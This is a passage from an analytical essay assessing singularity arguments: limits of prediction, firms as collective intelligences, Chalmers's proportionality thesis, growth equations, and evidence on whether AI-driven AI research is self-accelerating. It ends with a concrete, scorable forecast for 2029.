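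As a best guess about the singularity, the reader spread the probability evenly over the possibilities, but the result depends on how someone divides them up. If the list is "humans survive" and "humans die out", extinction gets 50 per cent. If the list separates three ways of surviving, extinction gets 25 per cent, although nobody has learned anything new. A person who had no idea of the range of possibilities would have nothing to spread the probability over. The reader did have a list, so the singularity he described is more like the loaded die than the crate.

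The statistics of markets are also less reliable than his reply implies. On 19 October 1987 the main index of American shares fell by about 20 per cent. It normally moves by about 1 per cent a day, so if its movements followed a bell curve, a fall that large would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe. In Russia, investors who had studied decades of share prices lost everything after the 1917 revolution, and they could not have estimated that risk from the prices. The known distribution holds only while the institutions behind it last. Szabo's comparison therefore works better for revolutions than for ordinary trading.

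### Printing and language

Szabo used such cases himself when another reader said that people at least know in general what the world will be like. He asked how many people in the 1440s had imagined a society in which most people could read. The reader gave a more extreme example, saying that predicting the world after a singularity would be like trying to predict, before anyone could speak, how language would change human life.

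Suppose a merchant in Mainz saw Gutenberg's press in 1455 and tried to forecast the next two centuries. He could have guessed that books would get cheaper. Longer-term effects were harder to predict, even for people who knew books well. In 1492 the abbot Johannes Trithemius urged monks to keep copying by hand, partly because he expected a printed paper book to last two hundred years at most, yet many books from his lifetime are still readable. The merchant could not have given odds on the newspaper, which appeared in 1605, because nobody had thought of it. But he could have given good odds on much else, including that most Europeans would still work the land, bad harvests would still push up the price of bread, and the plague would return.

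Language is a more extreme case, because it made possible a huge number of things that earlier minds could not have represented. Nobody without language could have formulated the prediction "there will be courts of law", for example. Some predictions would still have held, since people with language would still eat, sleep, quarrel and die. The change also probably took so many generations that nobody lived through a break, and parents could foresee their children's lives fairly well throughout.

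Language therefore supports both sides. It shows that a change can go far beyond a market crash, as Szabo's reader said, but also that a complete transformation need not create a date beyond which people can't predict. Vinge's prediction horizon would differ from these cases in how close it comes. If people could see only a year ahead, they could not sensibly choose a degree or take out a mortgage. Another of Szabo's readers suspected that the future becomes baffling sooner than it used to, so that someone carried from 1960 to 2010 would be more surprised than someone carried from 1600 to 1650. Forecasters could test this by recording, each decade, how many years ahead their predictions still beat simple averages from the past.

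### Popper's argument about knowledge

Popper gave a general reason to expect surprises. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued in roughly these steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how their own scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.

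The middle step holds because anyone who could fully predict tomorrow's discovery would already have made it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated this in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents it. Popper extended the point to calculating machines and to societies of people trying to predict one another.

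If Popper is right, there is a prediction horizon even without a superintelligence. Vinge expected one because minds greater than ours would drive events, but Popper's argument also applies among equals. Knowing more than someone else can even make their discoveries easier to foresee. A teacher can predict what her pupils will find out in a physics lesson because she already knows it. A superintelligence might foresee human discoveries in the same way, though not its own.

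The argument does not rule out every long-range forecast. A demographer can estimate how many seventy-year-olds there will be in 2060, because those people have already been born. Popper said that economists could still predict what would happen under given conditions. He rejected predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge influences it.

People can predict that an advance in knowledge will happen without predicting how. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, predicted how many components engineers would fit on a chip ten years later. He was roughly right, though he couldn't have designed that chip at the time. In the same way, someone can forecast that machines will outdo people at designing machines without knowing what the design will be. Popper's argument counts against detailed forecasts, such as what a superintelligence will invent or what its society will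 be like.

The date of superintelligence is only partly predictable. If it requires an idea that nobody has had, nobody can calculate how long that idea will take to find. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the hope of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". By his own account, the physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. A forecaster can still use the time that similar problems have taken to estimate a wide range of dates, which is less precise than Kurzweil's forecast of 2045 but better than no estimate.

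### How well anyone can predict a life

People's lives are hard to predict even when no new discovery is involved. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how children in a long-running American study would be doing at 15. The study had followed more than 4,200 families since the child's birth. Contestants received 12,942 pieces of information about each family, all from before the child turned ten, and the age-15 results for 2,121 families. They had to predict six outcomes for the others, including the child's school grades, whether the household had suffered material hardship and whether the main carer had lost a job.

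The 160 teams could use any method, but Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) that the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple four-variable model built by a domain expert. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the top scores as 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job. On this scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody. A score of 0.19 means that the squared errors were 19 per cent smaller than those from guessing the average, so the typical error was only 10 per cent smaller.

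*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides prediction errors into two kinds. Irreducible error comes from differences among people who look identical in the data, so no method can remove it without new data. Learning error comes from poorly estimating the average outcome for a group of such people, and a better method can reduce it.

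To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One girl's father had died unexpectedly after the period covered by the contestants' data, and her mother had become depressed. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 had earned only 1.75. He attended an online school and had spent that term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. No forecaster, however intelligent, could have found either event in records that stopped at age nine.

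A more intelligent forecaster could reduce learning error, but later work on the same families has found little room for improvement. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median score was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict, such as the teenager's height, which scored about 0.6. But for the typical outcome, the elaborate procedure beat a model with a single predictor by only 0.01. Cantrell and colleagues did not test the newest methods, such as models pretrained on many other tables of data.

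A Dutch competition did include some of the newer ones. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict*, asked 147 researchers to predict which adults under 46 would have a child in the next three years. Some worked from a detailed survey and others from government registers covering the whole population. Each score in the table combines the share of new parents that a model identified with the share of its predicted births that happened. A perfect score is 1.

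| Basis of the prediction | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| What people said they intended | 0.64 | Not available |
| A language model trained further on life histories | Not entered | 0.57 |
| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.88 to 0.96 |

The ceiling comes from a simulation in which the forecaster knows everyone's plans perfectly and only luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception remains. The best models fell well short of it, so chance in reproduction doesn't explain all their errors. But the language model did no better than an older kind of model built from decision trees, and adding people to the register data beyond about 100,000 hardly helped. Asking people about their plans helped much more. When Sivak and colleagues added the register model's predictions to the survey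 model, its score rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people who had both register and survey data.

The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) likewise says that predictions of people's lives are limited mainly by the data and the processes that produce them, rather than by the choice of technique. A possible exception is *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a study in which language models predicted the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from essays they had written as children. The predictions were about as good as, or better than, those from genetic data or expert assessments. Even there, part of the gain may come from the essays themselves, which contain information that most surveys miss.

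These failures support Szabo's claim that unpredictability is normal, but they also support the reply to him. The Dutch researchers could not predict which people would have children, but a statistician could estimate in advance the share of adults who do so in three years, because that share, about 15 per cent in the registers, changes slowly. A superintelligence might collect better data, but some of the things that make societies hard to predict would limit its foresight too.

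### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

Damien Sullivan made the argument from collective intelligence in his first email to the 1998 discussion that Finney and colleagues preserve. Vinge had written a novel in which civilizations in a favoured part of the galaxy make devices that others can understand but not build. Sullivan compared these civilizations to the rich countries of Earth, where literacy, reliable contracts and prices let people form large organizations. Companies form when there is something to build and dissolve when there isn't. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, and concluded that people could already produce superintelligences.

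He did not think a company was conscious. Its chief executive makes an ordinary human decision, but it rests on far more information-processing than a human could do. Sullivan thought that linking brains directly would transform what it meant to be a person, though an economist might notice only a modest rise in output. Vinge took seriously a related idea, a gentle transition in which humanity and its technology become one vast organism. He recalled an audience member at a 1982 conference telling him that this version had already happened centuries ago.

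In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a blog post he introduced as a "semi-crank pet notion", the statistician Cosma Shalizi wrote that the singularity was the industrial revolution and that it was over by the end of 1918. By his account, all the usual signs had appeared. Technology had grown exponentially and unpredictably, daily life had changed beyond recognition, and people had come to depend on machines. Markets and modern bureaucracies were vast inhuman systems for processing information, which kept expanding and treated the people in them as disposable.

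Whether such systems are superintelligent depends on the task. Building an airliner can be divided into thousands of jobs, and a company does it far better than any individual could. Chess is harder to divide. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won an internet game against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries, who voted on each move with a day to think and advice from strong young players. A company could hire the world champion, but it would play only as well as he does. When one mind has to hold the whole problem at once, an organization may do no better than its best member.

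Firms therefore fall short of Bostrom's definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains, and even further short of Good's. Sullivan's argument works only against someone who defines a singularity as the arrival of *anything* that outperforms people at some important task. That standard was met long before companies existed, since any tribe could carry a heavier log than its strongest member could.

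Shalizi's claim that a singularity has already happened holds up better because it doesn't depend on firms being minds. He says these systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating". The industrial revolution was plainly an acceleration and a break in history, so he is right if that is all "singularity" means. But in that case the forecast becomes more credible, since someone who thinks a singularity has already happened can hardly say that one is impossible.

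### Brains and civilizations

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, used the power of societies to argue against Good's version. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that most human intelligence is outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. A child who grows up without human company does not become a scientist, however good her brain is. No single brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself. Civilization might, but it improves itself through the work of billions of people, and a clever machine would be one more contributor. In his view, if one part of this system became smarter, the rest would hold it back and prevent an explosion.

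Yudkowsky replied the following month that chimpanzees show brains matter too. In a 1931 experiment, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua had much the same surroundings as the boy but never learned to talk. Achievement seems to need both a suitable brain and a culture. A child without culture lacks one and a chimpanzee raised among people lacks the other, so we can't learn from either case how much a better brain could do with the culture that people already have.

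In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing against itself. It studied no human games, although people had been passing on knowledge of Go for more than two thousand years. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This approach suits Go because a computer can play millions of games without outside data, whereas in medicine a program cannot find out whether a drug works from self-play alone.

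Chollet's premise also gives a reason to expect more from machines, though he did not intend it to. If most human intelligence is stored in books and other records, a machine can draw on it by reading them. Language models learn from a large share of what people have written, so a new model doesn't start from the same point as a child raised without human contact.

More recent work keeps Chollet's emphasis on society but does not share his doubts about an explosion. In 2025 Shalizi, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans argued in *Science* that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, markets and bureaucracies. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They hold that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new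 social units rather than better individual brains. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the economy, and say the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

Evans and colleagues see something similar inside AI models. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 handle hard problems better partly because they produce an internal debate that checks different perspectives against one another. Strengthening this debate made the models more accurate. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to grow like a city, from billions of people working with even more AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

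Their history understates the role of brains. Human brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Gua's failure to learn to speak suggests that language needed a brain able to learn it. An internal debate is also less social than a debate in a parliament, where members have different interests and know different things. All the speakers in an internal debate come from one model, with one owner and one body of training.

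Even if Evans and colleagues are right, Good's argument still stands, because it depends on machines designing better machines, which a city of AI agents could do as well as a single mind. Evans and colleagues also write that the explosion is, in a real sense, "already here", but their evidence shows people and agents working together in new ways, which is much less than Good predicted.

### Where the comparison fails

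Firms and markets are the best available examples of intelligence on a scale larger than one person. They differ from the machines in the forecasts in at least four ways: speed, unity of purpose, ease of copying, and dependence on human members.

A company can be much bigger than a person but not much quicker, because its members think at human speed and share what they know by talking and writing. That slow pace gave societies time to respond to industry. Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered cotton mill in 1771, and Britain passed its first effective factory act 62 years later, in 1833. A society of machines that thought a thousand times faster would do 62 years of thinking in about three weeks. Building factories would still take longer, but a parliament might have time to debate the matter only once.

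Organizations also find it hard to pursue a consistent goal. Suppose three directors have to choose between a new factory, a pay rise and a dividend. The first ranks them in that order, the second ranks them pay rise, dividend, factory, and the third ranks them dividend, factory, pay rise. A majority prefers the factory to the pay rise, the pay rise to the dividend, and the dividend to the factory, so the board has no consistent goal even though each director does. A market has no goal at all. A machine could pursue one aim consistently, which would make it more effective than a board of the same ability, though many machines with conflicting aims would be more like a market.

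A firm also cannot duplicate its best engineer. Raising and training another takes more than twenty years, and she will be a different person. Evans and colleagues point out that AI agents can already split into copies, share out a task and recombine the results. Copying would let a machine workforce grow as fast as its supply of computers. Copies would be less useful as advisers, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. If three people are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 90 per cent of the time. A vote among three equally accurate copies that always agree is still right only 80 per cent of the time.

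Finally, firms need people. No one understands a whole 747, but every part has someone who understands it, and an investigator can question those people. Employees can also refuse an order, resign or go to the newspapers. This safeguard is weaker than it appears, because people can depend on a system as much as it depends on them. A baker cannot lower the price of flour by refusing to pay it, since the miller will sell to someone else. Still, a market would stop if everyone stopped trading, whereas machines that could run their own factories and power stations would not need human workers.

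## What can be forecast about machines that improve machines

The machines in Good's argument would design their own successors, and each successor would be better at designing the next. Good described this loop as a rise in intelligence, which has no agreed scale. An engineer could instead describe it by its inputs, such as hours of research and computing power, and its outputs, such as the performance of the next machine.

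### Chalmers's argument

The most careful version of Good's argument comes from Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. Before long, AI will exist.
2. Soon after AI exists, so will AI+.
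3. Soon after AI+ exists, so will AI++.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers did not count every possible obstacle to a singularity as a defeater, because the argument would then amount only to the claim that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

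He gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Both reasons could fail if human intelligence depended on something non-physical, or if it evolved only through extraordinary luck.

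The second premise depends on how people build AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level minds but isn't extendible, because improving the process doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain isn't obviously extendible either, since a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems all come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

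The argument depends most on its third premise, which relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first maker. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no machine is ever as much as 22 per cent more intelligent than the first maker.

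Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing the design ability of Turing, who invented the computer, with that of an average person, who would invent nothing important. *Against the singularity hypothesis* replies that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Thorstad adds that many people of the time were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer, so the example concerns design skill rather than intelligence. Both criticisms are fair. The thesis has also had less attention than it deserves. Chalmers called it the argument's most crucial assumption, and he was mildly disappointed two years later that none of the 26 commentaries he answered had focused on it.

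A "proportionate" increase in intelligence makes sense only on a scale, and Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another. He also gives a version that replaces the word "intelligence" with two capacities, *G* and *H*. *G* helps a system that has it create systems with more *G*, as programming ability might. *H* is a capacity that people care about and that rises with *G*.

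This version can fail if *G* stops amplifying itself, if *H* does not follow *G*, or if people and machines choose not to use their abilities. Chalmers thought the last was the most likely obstacle. Programming ability has no natural unit either, so changing the terms does not remove the need for a scale, but it does let a forecaster choose a *G* that has one.

### The growth equation

A standard equation for self-amplifying growth is

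d*I*/d*t* = *k* × *I*^*p*

Here *I* is whatever the machines are improving, d*I*/d*t* is how fast it rises, and *k* sets the basic pace. The exponent *p* measures the feedback. If *p* is 0, there is no feedback, and *I* rises by the same amount every year. The higher *p* is, the more each gain speeds up the next. In the table, *I* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.1 a year.

| *p* | *I* after 5 years | *I* after 10 years | Later |
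|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | Keeps rising, but by a shrinking percentage each year |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| 1.1 | 1.67 | 2.87 | Infinite after 100 years |
| 2 | 2 | Infinite | |

Growth reaches a singularity in finite time only if *p* is above 1, and it does so after 1/((*p* − 1) × *k*) years. If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. The rows for 1 and 1.1 differ by about 5 per cent after a decade, so a forecaster with ten years of slightly noisy data could not tell which of the two they were observing.

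The exponent *p* has no meaning until we choose a scale for *I*. Epoch AI's index, for instance, scores models' capabilities in points. If the leading score rose by the same number of points every year, *p* would be 0. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, measure capability as *e* raised to the power of that index. On their scale, the same progress would be exponential growth, and *p* would be 1. A claim about how many operations a computer performs each second avoids this problem because it has a unit.

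### Yudkowsky's calculation

In a 1996 calculation that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky assumed that computing speed doubles every two years and that human-level AIs take over designing computers. After two years, the AIs' speed doubles. They can then do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on, approaches four years, at which point the AIs would be infinitely fast.

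This result depends on the assumption that every doubling takes two years of *thinking* and nothing else, however fast the machines already are. The time to double is then inversely proportional to speed, which is the growth equation with *p* at 2. On this schedule the twentieth doubling takes two minutes, in which the AIs would have to design a processor, manufacture it and move themselves onto it.

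Suppose instead that each doubling also needs a fixed six months in a factory. The first doubling takes two and a half years, the second takes one and a half, and later intervals shrink towards six months. Growth becomes roughly exponential, so there is no singularity. But the AIs would still be about a thousand times faster after nine years, far more than Moore's law would predict.

Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 on this basis. He later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing the argument from hardware trends.

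### Are good ideas getting harder to find?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the growth that singularity advocates predict. He argues that they need intelligence to rise at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, and that such a strong claim needs correspondingly strong evidence.

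One of Thorstad's objections is that discoveries get harder to make as research proceeds, just as fish get harder to catch once the ones near the surface are gone. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of inflation-adjusted spending on drug research produced over forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so machines would run out of easy discoveries too.

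He is right about that, but if machines do the research, the workforce grows as well, and the outcome depends on whether difficulty or the workforce grows faster. Moore's law gives a rough comparison. With a doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteenfold rise in effort means each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the last. In Yudkowsky's calculation, the researchers become 100 per cent faster with each doubling. Adding Thorstad's 14 per cent would delay the point at which speed becomes infinite from four years to about four years and eight months, and lower *p* from 2 to about 1.8.

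The historical decline in the productivity of chip research is therefore far too slow to stop the loop by itself. The 1996 prediction still fails, because thinking faster doesn't shorten the wait for a factory to be built. The chip record is also weak evidence about fields where research has become harder more quickly, such as drug development.

The same evidence weakens a model in Bostrom's 2014 book even more. In that model, machine intelligence becomes infinite in 18 months. Progress depends on design effort divided by the difficulty of improving the system. A more intelligent machine contributes more effort, and Bostrom also assumes that difficulty falls as intelligence rises. Once the machine does nearly all the work, these two effects together make *p* equal to 2. He based the falling difficulty on the idea that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant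 effort, but the eighteenfold rise shows that effort was not constant.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

A process can run no faster than its slowest part allows. If programmers speed up the parts that take nine-tenths of a program's running time but can't speed up the rest, the program will never run more than ten times as fast. Thorstad expects the improvement of AI to depend on many parts that are hard to speed up, including mines, chip factories and power stations, and any one of them is enough to slow the whole process.

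According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that the people who review it have already become the constraint.

The best reply is that bottlenecks limit an acceleration but don't necessarily make it small. Research that ran ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into a year. Companies also have a strong reason to work on whatever slows them down. Anthropic, for example, presumably wants machines to take over code review. If the part that stays slow shrinks from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, the maximum speed-up rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Thorstad's argument succeeds against forecasts of infinite acceleration and of a takeoff in days, which Bostrom considered likely enough to plan for. It is weaker against a forecast of a tenfold acceleration that lasts a few years.

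Szabo applies the objection to every route, arguing that physical limits eventually flatten all such growth curves. Thorstad gives transistors as an example. The best ones are only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce more heat than engineers can easily remove, and each new factory costs billions of dollars.

Chalmers replies that the limits probably lie far above the human brain. The fastest nerves carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels at about 200 million metres a second. A distant limit would prevent infinite growth but change little else. In the row of the growth table where *p* is 2, *I* reaches 100 after 9.9 years. If growth instead slows to zero as *I* approaches a ceiling of 1,000, *I* reaches 100 after 9.95 years and 900 after about 10.1.

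A particular technology can still reach its limit early, as silicon may, and a replacement may not be ready in time. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the current trend is unlikely to level off or be stopped by energy and chip shortages, because no flattening is visible yet. The lack of flattening is weak evidence, since a curve that levels off looks exponential until it nears its ceiling.

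### Sublinear returns

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware behind it. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, and he doubts anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

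This is a good objection to forecasting intelligence by extrapolating hardware. But here too, whether progress is linear depends on the scale. A lead of 400 points on the chess rating scale means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

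Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and says that nobody has. METR has since published one, which is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. In 2025 METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little more than threefold a year. Training compute grew four- to fivefold a year over a similar period, so task length grew somewhat more slowly than compute, but much faster than Thorstad's examples would suggest.

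### What anyone has counted

Task length is one of three things a forecaster could use in place of *I*. It is the easiest to understand because hours are familiar, but models have become too capable for the current test to measure well. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to time people doing them, and timing even one month-long task is expensive.

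Models now score near the maximum on other tests as well. CORE-Bench measures whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. Success rates rose from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. With so little room left for scores to rise, the test can't show whether models are now improving faster.

A second candidate is the share of AI research that AI does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes an index of this that Anthropic published in September 2026. The index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per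 cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic got these figures. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude was in effect rating its own contribution, and Anthropic sells Claude. That doesn't make the result wrong, but if Claude was generous in rating tasks near the boundary between AL3 and AL4, a lot of work could have ended up on the wrong side.

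Even an accurate share is a poor guide to speed. If the 26 per cent took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other work, or smaller, if people spend the saved time checking. A share also can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can't show explosive growth. It measures how much of the improvement process is automated, but not how much each round of improvement achieves.

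The third candidate is research output, which is closest to what Good had in mind and hardest to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect several attempts to measure it. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's own researchers estimated about four times. People are bad at judging their own productivity, and a 2025 experiment found that AI slowed experienced programmers down.

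METR (2026) made a similar complaint about Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It argued that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. A forecast that treats full automation as the start of the acceleration might therefore miss most of it.

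### How strong the feedback is

AI progress could accelerate because of more money and chips, so acceleration alone wouldn't prove that machines were driving it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether progress would keep speeding up if nobody added staff or computing power from outside. They call this self-sustaining acceleration and reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in finite time.

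Their version of *I* is algorithmic efficiency, which has a natural unit. Efficiency doubles when developers find a way to reach the same performance with half the training compute. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. Here *p* is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Growth accelerates by itself if *p* is above 1 and gradually dies away if it is below 1.

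The loop has three links, and they found usable estimates for only the first two:

- Efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and computing power have also roughly tripled, so doubling research effort should eventually double efficiency.
- Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to Epoch's index.
- Each extra point makes the company's research more productive by some unknown percentage.

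If each point raises researchers' productivity by at least 15 per cent, 4.5 points are enough to double research effort again, and the loop sustains itself. To estimate the percentage, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assumed that the earlier model gave researchers no clear benefit and that the later one made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported. That works out to 9 per cent a point. Doubling research effort would then raise productivity by only about half, the next gain would be smaller, and the loop would die out.

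They describe this as very rough. Their list of published estimates includes some in which efficiency grew less than threefold a year and one in which it grew tenfold. Using these rates in the same formula, with the other inputs held fixed, moves the threshold considerably.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Extra research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | 15 per cent |
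| 10-fold | 7 per cent |

On the last row, 9 per cent would be enough, but that figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4 per cent a point, which is too little on every row. Labour is also only part of research. OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other work besides final training runs, and researchers who think faster still have to wait for experiments to finish.

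An average can also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those would have added about 19 per cent, above the 15 per cent threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep growing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The evidence supports saying that such acceleration has probably not started yet much better than it supports ruling it out. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and AI labour, which they mostly haven't done so far.

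The loop might also accelerate without much effect outside the laboratory. Machines could become excellent at tasks with quick, clear results, such as making training cheaper, while improving slowly at work that takes longer to judge. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. This is Chalmers's worry about *G* and *H* in economists' terms.

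Politics could stop either kind. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects. Chalmers expected defeaters of this sort, but he had in mind governments and reluctant machines rather than local opposition.

### A forecast

Here is a forecast with a quantity, a threshold, a date and a probability, followed by a rule for deciding the result:

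> There is a 10 per cent chance that, within a twelve-month period ending no later than the end of 2029, at least one developer will cut the computing power it needs to train a language model to a fixed level of performance by a factor of 27 or more, with AI leading at least nine-tenths of that developer's AI research during that period.

The factor of 27 represents three years of tripling compressed into one. The second condition is there because people might find a shortcut by themselves, which would not be evidence about machines that improve machines. Outside evaluators would choose the tests and the performance level in advance, inspect the training records, and have people rate a sample of the research tasks. They would also have to forbid training the cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, since that would copy an earlier achievement. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude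 drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to its employees'. The forecast would count as false if no developer opened its records or if governments halted the research.

The probability comes from forecasts on a similar question. In August 2025, METR reported forecasts of whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median probability was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among forecasters with strong records. A forecaster who thinks events since then have made an acceleration more likely could reasonably give a higher probability, and scoring the forecasts in 2030 would show who had judged better.

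This forecast leaves out most of what made the singularity famous. It could come true with machines that are very good at training language models but mediocre at medicine, diplomacy or comforting a child. One such year would not show that the next would be faster, so it would not establish that *p* is above 1. The forecast also doesn't cover whether people could foresee what followed. It could fail even if something close to Good's explosion happened more slowly, over twenty or thirty years, or by a route that made models more capable without making them cheaper to train.
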